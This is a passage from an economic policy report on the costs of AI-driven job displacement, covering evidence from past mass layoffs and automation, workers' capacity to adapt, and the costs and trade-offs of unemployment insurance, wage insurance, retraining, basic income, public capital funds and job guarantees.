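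Consumer gains are probably spread more evenly than profits, because a cleaner can use the same free chatbot as a shareholder. But the $97 billion was less than 1 percent of what American workers earned that year, and the average user's gain of about $1,200 is worth about a week's pay to someone who lost a $60,000 job. That person also couldn't spend the gain on rent, because it comes as a service rather than money.

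## What losing a job costs and who can move to another

Most people who lose a job eventually find another, so the lasting cost depends mainly on what the next job pays. Several studies of earlier job losses tracked the same people for years, unlike the official survey of displaced workers.

### Pay after a mass layoff

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers*, used Pennsylvania's quarterly earnings records from 1974 to 1986. They followed people who had at least six years with one employer by 1980 and then left as that employer shrank by 30 percent or more, and compared their earnings with those of people who kept the same employer throughout. The table shows average annual earnings, in 1987 dollars, for those who left in late 1981.

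| Group | 1974–79 | 1986 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left a shrinking employer | $21,868 | $19,759 | −$2,109 |
| Stayed with one employer | $24,672 | $27,767 | +$3,095 |

The displaced workers earned about $2,100 less than before and missed the $3,100 rise that the others got, so their full loss was about $5,200 a year. Across all the layoffs in the study, the loss in the fifth year was about 25 percent of what people had earned in 1979, and it had barely shrunk since the third year. If it lasted until retirement, at most a quarter of the total would come from time out of work, and the rest from lower pay in later jobs. *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) also found that lower hourly pay accounted for most of the earnings loss among people in Washington State who lost jobs in the recession after the 2008 financial crisis.

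The 25 percent estimate may be too low, because Jacobson and colleagues excluded the quarter of departing workers who never again had earnings in the state's records. Some of those people had moved away or started businesses, but others were probably unemployed. Counting them all as earning nothing would add about 15 percentage points to the estimated loss.

Three-quarters of the displaced workers came from manufacturing, so the average may be a poor guide to losses from AI. Workers from steel and other primary metals lost 40 percent, while those from professional, business and entertainment services lost 14 percent and those from finance, insurance and property lost 3.5 percent. Office workers displaced by AI might lose more than the finance workers did, because finance was growing in the 1980s and an analyst whose employer closed could look for the same work elsewhere. That search would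 be much harder if AI reduced the need for analysts everywhere. Factory workers who found another manufacturing job lost 17 to 19 percent, compared with 38 percent for those who had to leave manufacturing.

These losses also apply to long-serving staff, who made up only about 18 percent of displaced workers in the early 1980s. Few people will suffer such a loss unless AI takes over work faster than staff leave on their own.

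### Factory towns after 2000

Chinese imports eliminated 1.5 to 2 million factory jobs in the United States between 2000 and 2007, according to *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*, an essay from the Washington research organisation Equitable Growth. That was between 1 and 1.5 percent of American jobs, but the losses were concentrated in places that made furniture, textiles and electronics.

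In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared commuting zones, areas where people both live and work. A zone's exposure depended on which goods its factories made before the Chinese imports arrived. By 2019, the fall in the share of adults with any job was about 86 percent as large as the fall in the share with factory jobs. The damage was worse in places with few graduates or a narrow range of industries, and government payments replaced very little of the lost income.

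A later study, *Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), followed individuals through employers' records from 2000 to 2019 to separate what happened to the towns from what happened to the workers. For every 100,000 working-age residents in 2000, a heavily exposed zone (one standard deviation above average) lost 1,400 factory jobs relative to a typical one. It also gained 3,500 other jobs, with nearly all of the net increase coming after 2010. But its population grew too, and the share of adults with a job was still about 1 percentage point lower in 2019.

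A town's job count can recover while the people who lost their jobs remain worse off. Most of the new jobs were in shops, restaurants, clinics and schools, and went mainly to immigrants and to people who had been children in 2000. The original factory workers became less likely to move away, and on average their earnings never fully recovered. Those who had been in the top third of American earners had nearly caught up by 2019, but many in the bottom third had stopped working.

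Equitable Growth suggests that people stayed because they had family nearby, moving was expensive, housing had become cheaper where they were, and the other places that needed their skills were losing factories too.

AI would probably spread job losses more evenly across the country than Chinese competition did, because every town has clerks. The closest parallel to the places that competition hit hardest would be a city that depends on one kind of office work, such as Manila with its call centres. AI could be worse in one respect, because it may keep improving while people are still adjusting. Chinese competition levelled off around 2010, which gave local economies a decade to adjust.

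### Telephone operators

Telephone automation resembles AI more closely because it replaced office workers. When a city's phone company installed dial telephones, it usually converted every customer at once, and the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, traced individual operators from one census to the next. Women often changed their names when they married, so the researchers used family trees from a genealogy website to find them ten years later. They compared operators in converted cities with operators in other cities, and compared both groups with similar women who had lived in the same neighbourhoods but held other jobs.

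Operators over 25 whose city converted in the decade after the census were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at the end of that decade. Operators of all ages who still worked were in occupations that paid about 5 percent less than the ones they would otherwise have had. These averages include the many operators who would have stopped working anyway, so the women who had wanted to stay probably lost much more.

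Young women who reached working age after the change did better. They were as likely to have a job as young women had been before it, and Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that their wages fell. More of them became secretaries and typists, often in industries that hadn't employed any before, and others worked in restaurants. But other jobs did not make up for the loss in cities dominated by manufacturing or in cities where the Great Depression had weakened demand.

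This is good evidence that an economy can replace one entry-level occupation within a decade or so. But operator jobs made up only about 2 percent of young women's employment, and AI affects many occupations at once. Secretarial work, which absorbed many would-be operators, is now highly exposed to AI.

### Starting a career in a weak labour market

Young people who can't get a first job in their field have no earlier salary to measure a loss against, so researchers study people who left college during recessions. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found that Canadian graduates who started in a typical recession earned about 9 percent less at first. Half of the gap had closed after five years, and all of it after ten. Lisa Kahn found longer-lasting losses among white American men who graduated between 1979 and 1989. For each extra percentage point of unemployment, their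 starting wages were 6 to 7 percent lower, and they still earned 2.5 percent less 15 years later.

The Canadian graduates caught up largely by moving to better-paying employers once those employers were hiring again. If AI does the work of trainee analysts, employers may never resume hiring for those jobs, and those trained for them could lose more than graduates do in a recession. People who can still choose another field may lose less, as the women who never became operators did.

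### Why changing occupation is hard

*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) reviews why some displaced workers lose more than others. One reason is that many skills are worth less in another occupation. Neffke and colleagues found that displaced workers who moved into more demanding jobs caught up with their expected earnings within seven years, while those who moved into less demanding jobs never did. Some of that difference may reflect which workers were able to get the more demanding jobs.

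How well people recover from losing a job also depends on their age and where they live. Farber found that displaced Americans aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find work again than those aged 35 to 44. In Sweden, Athey and colleagues found larger losses in thinly populated areas, where there are fewer employers. Savings let people search for longer but have less effect on their next salary. Card and colleagues found that severance pay worth two months' earnings lengthened the search without noticeably raising later wages.

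Studies disagree about whether educated workers lose more or less than others when they are displaced, which matters because the workers most exposed to AI are unusually well educated. Braga found that displaced Americans with bachelor's degrees took wage cuts of 20 percent, compared with 3 percent for people who hadn't finished high school. Athey and colleagues found that educated workers in Sweden had smaller losses than less educated ones.

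Even someone with useful skills and savings will struggle if many others are looking for the same jobs. In the Pennsylvania study, the fifth-year earnings loss was 34 percent for people displaced in Pittsburgh in 1982, when the steel industry was collapsing, and 19 percent for those displaced in Philadelphia in 1985. Nationally, Steven Davis and Till von Wachter estimated that men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs lost 1.4 years' worth of earnings over the following decades if unemployment was below 6 percent at the time, and 2.8 years' worth if it was above 8 percent.

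### Which exposed workers could adapt

Manning and Aguirre combined four of these barriers into an index of adaptive capacity, meaning workers' ability to get through a job loss at low cost. It covers 356 occupations and about 96 percent of US workers. For each occupation, they measured:

- typical savings, leaving out homes, cars and businesses, and subtracting unsecured debt
- the share of workers aged 55 or over, which counts against the occupation
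- how densely jobs are packed into the areas where its workers live
- how well its skills transfer to other occupations

They expressed each measure as a distance from the average, gave all four equal weight, and ranked the occupations by the result. A score of 14 means an occupation's typical worker is better placed than 14 percent of American workers.

Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, estimate that 37.1 million people work in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI, based on 2023 exposure ratings. Of these, 26.5 million are in occupations whose workers have above-average capacity to adapt to losing their jobs. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of all workers in the study, are in the bottom quarter for that capacity, and an estimated 86 percent of them are women.

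| Highly exposed occupation | Workers | Adaptive capacity (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 1.7 million | 14 |
| General office clerks | 2.5 million | 22 |
| Medical secretaries | 831,000 | 23 |
| Insurance sales agents | 469,000 | 24 |
| Web developers | 79,000 | 97 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 341,000 | 99 |

The 6.1 million figure is sensitive to small changes in method. The group consists of ten occupations, and 3.8 million of its workers are office clerks, medical secretaries and insurance agents, whose occupations score within three points of the cut-off of 25. Another version of Manning and Aguirre's study, which covers 300 occupations, gives a figure of 3.3 million. In both versions, the most vulnerable workers are mainly clerical. The scores also describe whole occupations, so a 56-year-old web developer in a small town may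 be much worse placed to find another job than a score of 97 suggests.

### If the other jobs shrink too

The strongest reason to doubt the index is that a transferable skill helps only if someone is hiring for it. Manning and Aguirre partly allow for this by giving more weight to occupations that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects to grow. An occupation's transferability is

T = Σ [E × S × (1 + g)] ÷ Σ [E × (1 + g)]

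where, for each possible destination, E is current employment, S is how similar the skills are, and g is projected growth over ten years.

Suppose an analyst could move to either of two occupations, each with a million jobs. One has a similarity of 0.9 and the other 0.6, and neither is growing, so T is 0.75. If AI eliminates half the jobs in the more similar occupation, T falls only to 0.70. If it eliminates half the jobs in both, T stays at 0.75, because the loss cancels out of the fraction. T measures how similar the remaining jobs are, but not how many there are or how many other people want them.

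Including savings, age and location doesn't correct for this, and the final ranking always puts a quarter of workers at the bottom, regardless of the job market. The index is therefore useful for comparing a secretary with a web developer, but it can't show how many people would find work after a large shock. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that it works best when job losses are isolated, and that job availability may matter more when AI affects related occupations at the same time.

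This weakens the reassuring result more than the worrying one. Financial analysts score 99 partly because their skills suit other professional jobs, but many of those jobs are also highly exposed. Clerks with little savings would struggle whether or not other jobs were exposed.

### Concentrated and widespread losses

A given number of job losses does more lasting harm when it falls on one place. Suppose 20 towns each have 2,000 vacancies a year that suit a displaced clerk. If 10,000 clerks lose their jobs in one town, there are five of them for every vacancy. If the losses are spread evenly across all 20 towns, each town has 500 displaced clerks and four vacancies for each of them. Losses concentrated in one occupation have the same effect, because people trained for the same work compete for the same few alternatives.

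Workers with high exposure to AI and low adaptive capacity are spread fairly evenly across American urban areas, but they are much more concentrated by occupation. They hold 3.9 percent of jobs in urban areas on average, and between 3.1 and 5.2 percent in nine out of ten of them. The highest shares are in state capitals and college towns, such as Springfield, Illinois, and Laramie, Wyoming, where governments and universities employ many clerks.

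But spreading job losses evenly across towns helps only if the total is small. If all 20 towns lost 10,000 clerical jobs each, every town would have five clerks per vacancy, so moving to another town would not help. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, occupations outside office work would have to grow by roughly 28 percent in under four years to absorb the people AI displaced. When the telephone exchanges closed, young women found other work because offices wanted typists. Displaced clerks would need some other kind of work to grow as quickly as typing did then.

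## When large-scale income support would be needed

A clerk who loses her job to AI might need six months of benefits while she looks for another, two years if nobody is hiring, or a permanent income if no job she can get pays enough to live on. The cost to the government depends on which of these becomes common and how many people need help at once.

### Three situations

In the mildest case, AI removes jobs in a few occupations or towns while employers elsewhere keep hiring. Unemployment insurance can support workers while they look for work, training can help them change occupation, and wage insurance can replace part of the lost pay if their next job pays less. A payment to everyone would help these workers too, but nearly all the money would go to people who had not lost work or pay.

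In a large but temporary wave of unemployment, employers have few vacancies, so searching harder does little good and benefits have to last longer. Benefits also help unemployed people keep spending, which protects other people's jobs. The government can borrow to pay for them because the cost falls again when hiring recovers.

If many people's earning power falls permanently, paying benefits for longer only postpones the problem. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* for the United States (2026) argues that it becomes hard to justify basing benefits on a salary someone last earned years ago, and suggests moving benefits towards a common minimum. The government would also need a permanent source of money, such as new taxes or public stakes in the companies that profit from AI.

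| Situation | Support that fits | Sign that a country has entered it |
|---|---|---|
| Small or local losses | Unemployment insurance, wage insurance, training | Jobs or pay fall in some occupations or towns, while the national prime-age employment rate holds |
| Large, temporary wave | Longer benefits, payments to people without past earnings | Prime-age employment falls by several points, and finding work takes longer in unexposed occupations too |
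| Lasting fall in earnings | Permanent payments or a share of capital income | Output and job openings recover, but employment or typical pay doesn't |

The American prime-age employment rate held steady in November 2026, so any losses from AI there are still small or local.

A lasting fall in employment could at first look just like a temporary wave of job losses, especially if it began in a recession, as most earlier losses of routine jobs did. By 2012, after the 2008 financial crisis, American output had passed its old peak, but the prime-age employment rate was still about four percentage points below its 2007 level. Some economists blamed automation, but the rate had fully recovered by 2019. Job openings in 2012 were also well below their earlier level, which pointed to weak demand for workers in general. The table's last sign therefore requires job openings to recover first.

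A lasting fall in earnings could fail to show up in the unemployment rate at all. If pay adjusted quickly, as in one version of Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, office workers would mostly keep their jobs but earn far less. Anthropic uses unemployment as its main trigger because it is familiar and frequently measured, but also recommends watching labour force participation, underemployment, wages and the labour share.

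Waiting for certainty also has risks. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that much of the policy debate about Chinese imports took place after the damage was entrenched. They suggest that Congress could write triggers into law in advance. For example, the government might start buying company stock if capital's share of national income rose above a set level.

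### Whom unemployment insurance leaves out

Unemployment insurance generally pays a laid-off American about half of their former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks, though the rules vary by state. It suits job losses from AI in one respect, because workers do not have to prove what eliminated their job.

Unemployment insurance, the main American programme for people who lose work, requires a record of recent earnings. Suppose a firm cuts 100 junior posts that pay $50,000 each. Workers it lays off can each claim about $12,500 over 26 weeks. But if the firm cuts the posts by not replacing people who leave, the 100 graduates it would have hired can't claim anything. The best evidence of harm from AI so far concerns young people whom employers didn't hire, so the programme excludes the group most likely to have been affected.

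Unemployment insurance excludes most freelancers and people who quit. According to NELP, a workers' rights advocacy group, most jobless Americans aren't eligible for benefits.

A "jobseeker's allowance" would fill part of the gap. NELP's *The Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act Will Help Workers* describes a version that pays $250 a week to people who are looking for work but have little or no unemployment insurance, including new graduates. If a million people claimed it all year, it would cost $13 billion. Eligibility would be hard to check, because an official can't easily tell whether a freelance designer is out of work or having a slow month. Anthropic would pay new entrants to the workforce only after they had documented a period of job searching.

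Programmes that cover only losses caused by AI face a harder problem. Their model is Trade Adjustment Assistance, which from 1962 gave training and extra benefits to workers who lost jobs because of international trade. Its authorisation has lapsed, and workers who lost jobs after June 2022 cannot claim.

It is hard to prove that AI caused a job loss because AI often leaves no evidence comparable to the customs records for imports. Some workers lose their jobs because a competitor uses AI, even though their own employer doesn't. Employers' explanations are unreliable, and they would become less reliable if workers' benefits depended on them. A graduate who never got an interview couldn't prove that AI was the reason.

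As a compromise, Dynan and colleagues suggest accepting indirect evidence, such as a mass layoff, shrinking employment in the worker's occupation or a large drop in pay at the next job. This would include some people whose losses had nothing to do with AI, but that seems a minor drawback, since they need the money just as much.

Many other countries have much smaller safety nets to build on. Only 52 percent of the world's population has any social protection, according to International Labour Organization figures that Anthropic cites. A call-centre worker in Manila who loses her job to an American company's software can claim unemployment benefit for two months at most.

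### Comparing the costs

If an extra 5 percent of the American labour force were out of work, that would be 8.5 million people. If they had earned $60,000 each, replacing half of their pay for a year would cost $255 billion. Paying $1,000 a month to all of the country's roughly 270 million adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, nearly 13 times as much.

| Programme | Recipients | Payment per person per year | Cost per year | Share of current GDP (about $32 trillion) |
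|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 a month for an extra 5% of the workforce | 8.5 million | $12,000 | $102 billion | 0.3% |
| Half of lost pay for an extra 5% of the workforce | 8.5 million | $30,000 | $255 billion | 0.8% |
| Half of lost pay for the extra unemployed in the extreme scenario | 14 million | $30,000 | $420 billion | 1.3% |
| $1,000 a month for every adult | 270 million | $12,000 | $3.2 trillion | 10% |

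The targeted programme gives each displaced worker two and a half times as much as the universal one, at less than a tenth of the total cost. Dynan and colleagues estimate that a larger universal payment of $15,000 a year would cost over $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest.

Supporters of a basic income reply, fairly, that these totals exaggerate the burden because most people would get back money they had paid in tax. If a 15 percent sales tax paid for the $1,000 a month, someone who spent $80,000 a year would pay $12,000 and come out even, while someone who spent $30,000 would gain $7,500. But the government would still have to collect the whole amount. Americans consume roughly $22 trillion a year, so to raise enough, the tax would have to cover nearly everything, including rent, food and medical care. Most countries with such a tax exempt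 some of these.

The better argument for a universal payment is that it reaches graduates who haven't been hired and underpaid freelancers without requiring them to prove they qualify. Its cost disadvantage also shrinks as more people need help. If half of all adults needed $1,000 a month, paying everyone would cost only twice as much as paying those who needed it.

### Taxes when wages stop growing

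Governments tax wages more heavily than income from capital, so a falling labour share reduces revenue from each dollar of output. Faster growth raises total revenue because there is more output to tax. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios for 2030 give a rough idea of the net effect. Suppose the government taxes wages at 25 percent and capital income at 15 percent, close to the rates Dynan and colleagues use for the richest fifth of households.

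| | No AI | Substantial scenario | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 108.3 | 132.4 |
| Wages | 60 | 60.8 | 59.8 |
| Capital income | 40 | 47.5 | 72.6 |
| Tax revenue | 21 | 22.3 | 25.8 |
| Revenue as a share of output | 21% | 20.6% | 19.5% |

In the extreme scenario, revenue falls as a share of output, but total revenue rises by the equivalent of about $1.5 trillion a year in today's economy. That is more than three times the cost of replacing half the lost wages of 14 million people, but less than half the cost of the universal payment. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the economy* that with such growth, policymakers "should get ready to spend".

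The extra money depends on growth that may not happen. If the labour share fell to 45.2 percent and output didn't rise at all, revenue would drop from 21 to 19.5, a loss of nearly $500 billion a year just as more people needed support. Unemployment insurance would have a further problem because employers fund it through payroll taxes.

Dynan and colleagues' projections also show how much the taxation of capital matters. In their most disruptive scenario, AI boosts productivity growth by twice as much as they assume elsewhere, but all the extra income goes to owners of capital. After 30 years, federal debt is lower by 49 percent of GDP, no more than in a scenario with half the boost. If workers among the richest fifth shared in the gains, and so paid the higher rate on part of them, debt would be lower by 94 percent of GDP.

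A government could therefore raise taxes on capital. In the United States, the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a think tank, wants to tax more of the wealth from AI as it builds up or when heirs receive it, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. The usual objection is that higher taxes discourage investment or drive it abroad, which would slow the growth that was supposed to pay for the support. Taxing only AI companies would also require the government to define them, and it would have to decide whether to include, for example, a bank that builds its own models. A tax on consumption partly avoids both problems, but it falls on poor households unless the government exempts basic spending or returns the money.

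### Longer benefits, wage insurance and retraining

Strengthening unemployment insurance is the quickest option because the programme already exists. A bill that Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October 2026 would extend benefits to 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5 percent. It also includes a jobseeker's allowance and up to 26 more weeks of support for people who retrain after losing a job to new technology (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). National unemployment has reached 8.5 percent in only four downturns since 1948. In Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, it stays at 4.6 percent, so the extension wouldn't take effect, even for clerks who found that no one was hiring in their occupation.

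Critics object that longer benefits make people search less for work, an objection that is stronger when job losses are small and vacancies plentiful. Ioana Marinescu and Daphné Skandalis found that people search harder as their benefits run out. But when jobs are scarce, one person who searches harder mostly takes a vacancy that another would have filled. Anthropic cites studies of the 2008–09 recession and the pandemic in which longer benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work.

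Unemployment insurance stops when someone takes a new job, even a badly paid one, and wage insurance starts at that point. Trade Adjustment Assistance paid workers aged 50 or older half the gap between their old and new wages for up to two years. Under that formula, someone whose pay fell from $60,000 to $40,000 would get $10,000 a year, before any cap.

Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive (2024) measured the effect of wage insurance by comparing people who lost a job at 50, who were eligible, with similar people who lost one at 49, who were not. Eligible workers returned to work nearly four months sooner and earned over $18,000 more in total in the following years. The programme paid for itself because people who went back to work sooner drew less in other benefits and paid more tax.

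Wage insurance may encourage people to settle for a bad job. Earlier work by Hyman, Kovak and colleagues found no notable difference in long-run earnings, which suggests this did little harm. Anthropic notes that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. The American results also come from older workers who had jobs to go to. Wage insurance can't help someone with no job offer, or a graduate with no earlier wage to insure. Two years of payments is also short compared with the lasting losses some displaced workers suffer.

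Retraining is the most popular remedy in Congress. Many recent bills centre on it, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. Retraining has a mixed record. Lawrence Katz and colleagues found few large, lasting gains from American government training programmes in general, but substantial gains from programmes that train people for a specific industry with strong local demand. Those programmes screen applicants first, so they might do less for an average displaced worker. Hyman found that the training and other help in Trade Adjustment Assistance raised earnings, but the gain faded within ten years. Hyman suspects it faded because technology kept changing which skills employers wanted.

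The United States spends less than a fifth as much on training and employment services, relative to GDP, as the average advanced economy, so it could do more. But training only helps if it leads to a job, and a bookkeeper who retrains as a paralegal could find AI doing that work too.

### What basic income trials have found

The largest recent American trial of cash payments gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. Eva Vivalt and colleagues compared them with 2,000 people who received $50 a month. The larger payments reduced recipients' work by one to two hours a week, and their partners' work by about as much. These reductions are meaningful, but far from a mass withdrawal from work. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman of OpenAI helped to fund, ran the trial.

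People who know that payments will stop after three years have good reason to keep their jobs, so a permanent income might reduce work more. Alaska has paid residents a permanent dividend from its oil fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a year. Damon Jones and Marinescu found no fall in overall employment, but the dividend is much too small to live on. The closest test of payments to people out of work was in Finland, which gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018, whether or not they found a job. They worked about six days more in a year than a comparison group.

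None of these trials can show what would happen if AI had permanently reduced the number of jobs. Recipients lived where employers were still hiring, and were too few to affect wages, prices or taxes. Dynan and colleagues point out that in an economy with too few jobs, policymakers might not worry much if a basic income led some people to work less.

The size of the payment then becomes the bigger objection. The poverty line for a single American is slightly above $15,000 a year, so $1,000 a month ($12,000 a year) wouldn't support someone with no other income. If the government cut existing benefits to fund the payment, many poor families could lose out. Hilary Hoynes and Jesse Rothstein found that a basic income would give a much larger share of the money to childless, working-age people without disabilities than current programmes do.

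### A share of the capital

If AI moves income from wages to capital, another response is to give people capital. The government could hold company shares in a public fund and pay out some of the returns, or it could put shares in individual accounts.

Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* describes OpenAI's plan for a Public Wealth Fund that would include every citizen. In Texas, the 2026 Senate candidate James Talarico made an "AI dividend" central to his platform. It would give every American citizen a stake in AI companies, according to *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center* (Knight, 2026).

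Supporters of a public fund that owns company shares argue that ownership would be harder for a later Congress to reverse than a tax, and that companies have less reason to avoid paying shareholders than to avoid paying taxes. But a $1 trillion fund that paid out 4 percent a year would give each adult only about $150 a year. Paying every adult $1,000 a month at that rate would take a fund of about $80 trillion, or two and a half years of the country's output. A fund could grow large enough to be useful over decades, especially if AI companies' shares rose sharply, but it couldn't support people who lost their jobs in 2028.

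Buying the shares also costs money. If the government borrowed that money, taxpayers would bear the loss when share prices fell. A fund that invested only in AI companies would do worst if AI fell short of expectations, although fewer people would then need its payments. Officials might also use the shares to favour particular firms.

### Replacing the job or the income

Income replaces only part of what people lose with a job. In a 2025 survey of 12,000 Americans that Dynan and colleagues cite, 67 percent said a future in which robots left most people without traditional jobs would be mostly bad because people need jobs for purpose and dignity. In an experiment in a refugee camp, Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues found that paid work improved people's wellbeing more than cash alone. Two-thirds of the participants given work were willing to work for a while without pay.

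This is the main argument for the government to offer jobs itself. During the Great Depression, the Civilian Conservation Corps and the Works Progress Administration each employed about 3 million Americans, out of a labour force of about 50 million. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill to pay for work in construction, child care and elder care if AI causes mass unemployment. A tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, would fund it. Care work is more promising than construction, which now needs skills and equipment that a displaced clerk doesn't have. But care work takes patience and physical effort, so not every former analyst would be good at it.

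Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs (2022) asked how a planner who wanted to maximize total wellbeing would respond as machines made human work less valuable. They concluded that the planner would phase out work gradually, starting with people whose work produces little and who get little from it besides pay. Support would shift from benefits tied to employment towards an unconditional income.

An unconditional income would let people decide for themselves whether to keep their jobs, and those who disliked their work would leave first. No official could judge how much each person's job means to them. Evidence from Germany also weakens the objection that people need work. Clemens Hetschko and colleagues found that long-term unemployed Germans became much more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired, although their days presumably changed little. Some of the unhappiness of unemployment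 may therefore come from failing to do what others expect. Those expectations could change if many people stopped working, though no one knows how fast.

### Anthropic's tiers and other proposals

Anthropic's framework links its proposals to the unemployment rate:

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for everyone, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that retain and redeploy staff |
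| About 10% | Automatic extensions of unemployment benefits, payments to people who have used up their benefits or can't get a first job |
| Above historical peaks | Benefits that move towards a common minimum, new taxes, possibly a basic income or a public fund |

At 10 percent, the company would also support rules to slow displacement, provided they applied to every firm. For the highest tier, it names possible taxes, including some on AI use that it would have to pay itself, but says it isn't ready to advocate any specific policy.

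The thresholds suit a temporary rise in unemployment better than a lasting fall in earnings. In the extreme scenario that Anthropic's institute later published, unemployment reaches 11.9 percent, below the 14.8 percent of April 2020. Capital owners would by then receive more than half of national income, but unemployment would still be too low to trigger the framework's redistribution plans. Anthropic also warns that some measures for the lower tiers could do harm if the change were permanent, because they strengthen the link between having a job and having an income.

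Anthropic has an interest in public support that lets it keep selling AI. Its accounts could hold shares in AI companies, which would give voters a reason to want those companies to prosper. OpenAI has a similar conflict of interest, since it needs a great deal of electricity and its plan combines a stronger safety net with faster construction of the electrical grid, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). Elon Musk, who also owns an AI company, has called for a government-funded "universal high income", according to *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026), written for a network that promotes basic income.

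Politicians have electoral incentives to propose such bills, and several of these appeared shortly before the November 2026 elections. Senator Mark Kelly proposed a federal trust fund for workers, funded by the companies that benefit most from AI (*Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026). Wyden paired his benefits bill with a tax on data centres. Blake judged in October that it was unlikely to get through a Republican-controlled committee.

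### What economists and the public would choose

Karger and colleagues asked respondents to their forecasting survey which policies the United States should adopt, and specified the terms of each. Retraining would provide up to $25,000 a year for two years, and better unemployment insurance would replace 75 percent of a worker's old salary for up to 18 months. Basic income would give every adult $1,000 a month, funded by a 15 percent value-added tax, and the job guarantee would offer work at $15 an hour or more.

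| Group | Retraining | Better unemployment insurance | Basic income | Job guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 71.8% | 62.3% | 37.4% | 13.7% |
| AI experts | 69.2% | 55.8% | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| Superforecasters | 76.3% | 63.2% | 39.5% | 28.9% |
| Public | 78.5% | 64.0% | 47.9% | 57.1% |

The public supports retraining and better insurance as strongly as economists do, but it supports a job guarantee much more strongly. Economists opposed the guarantee even though they expected it to raise labour force participation by 1 to 2 percentage points, more than any other policy in the survey. They expected the basic income to lower participation by 2 percentage points and leave GDP growth unchanged.

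These answers don't show what economists would want if AI permanently lowered many people's earnings, because Karger and colleagues didn't tie the question to any scenario. The median economist expected unemployment of only 6 percent in 2030 even if AI progressed rapidly, and retraining is a sensible choice for someone who expects most displaced workers to find jobs. Some respondents wrote that rapid AI progress would make a basic income inevitable, and several economists doubted that retraining could keep up with such progress.

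The survey of 12,000 Americans included an extreme case in which robots and AI do almost all paid work and goods are plentiful. Even then, more people chose a guaranteed public job (39 percent) than a universal monthly payment (31 percent), and only 6 percent wanted the government to provide neither.
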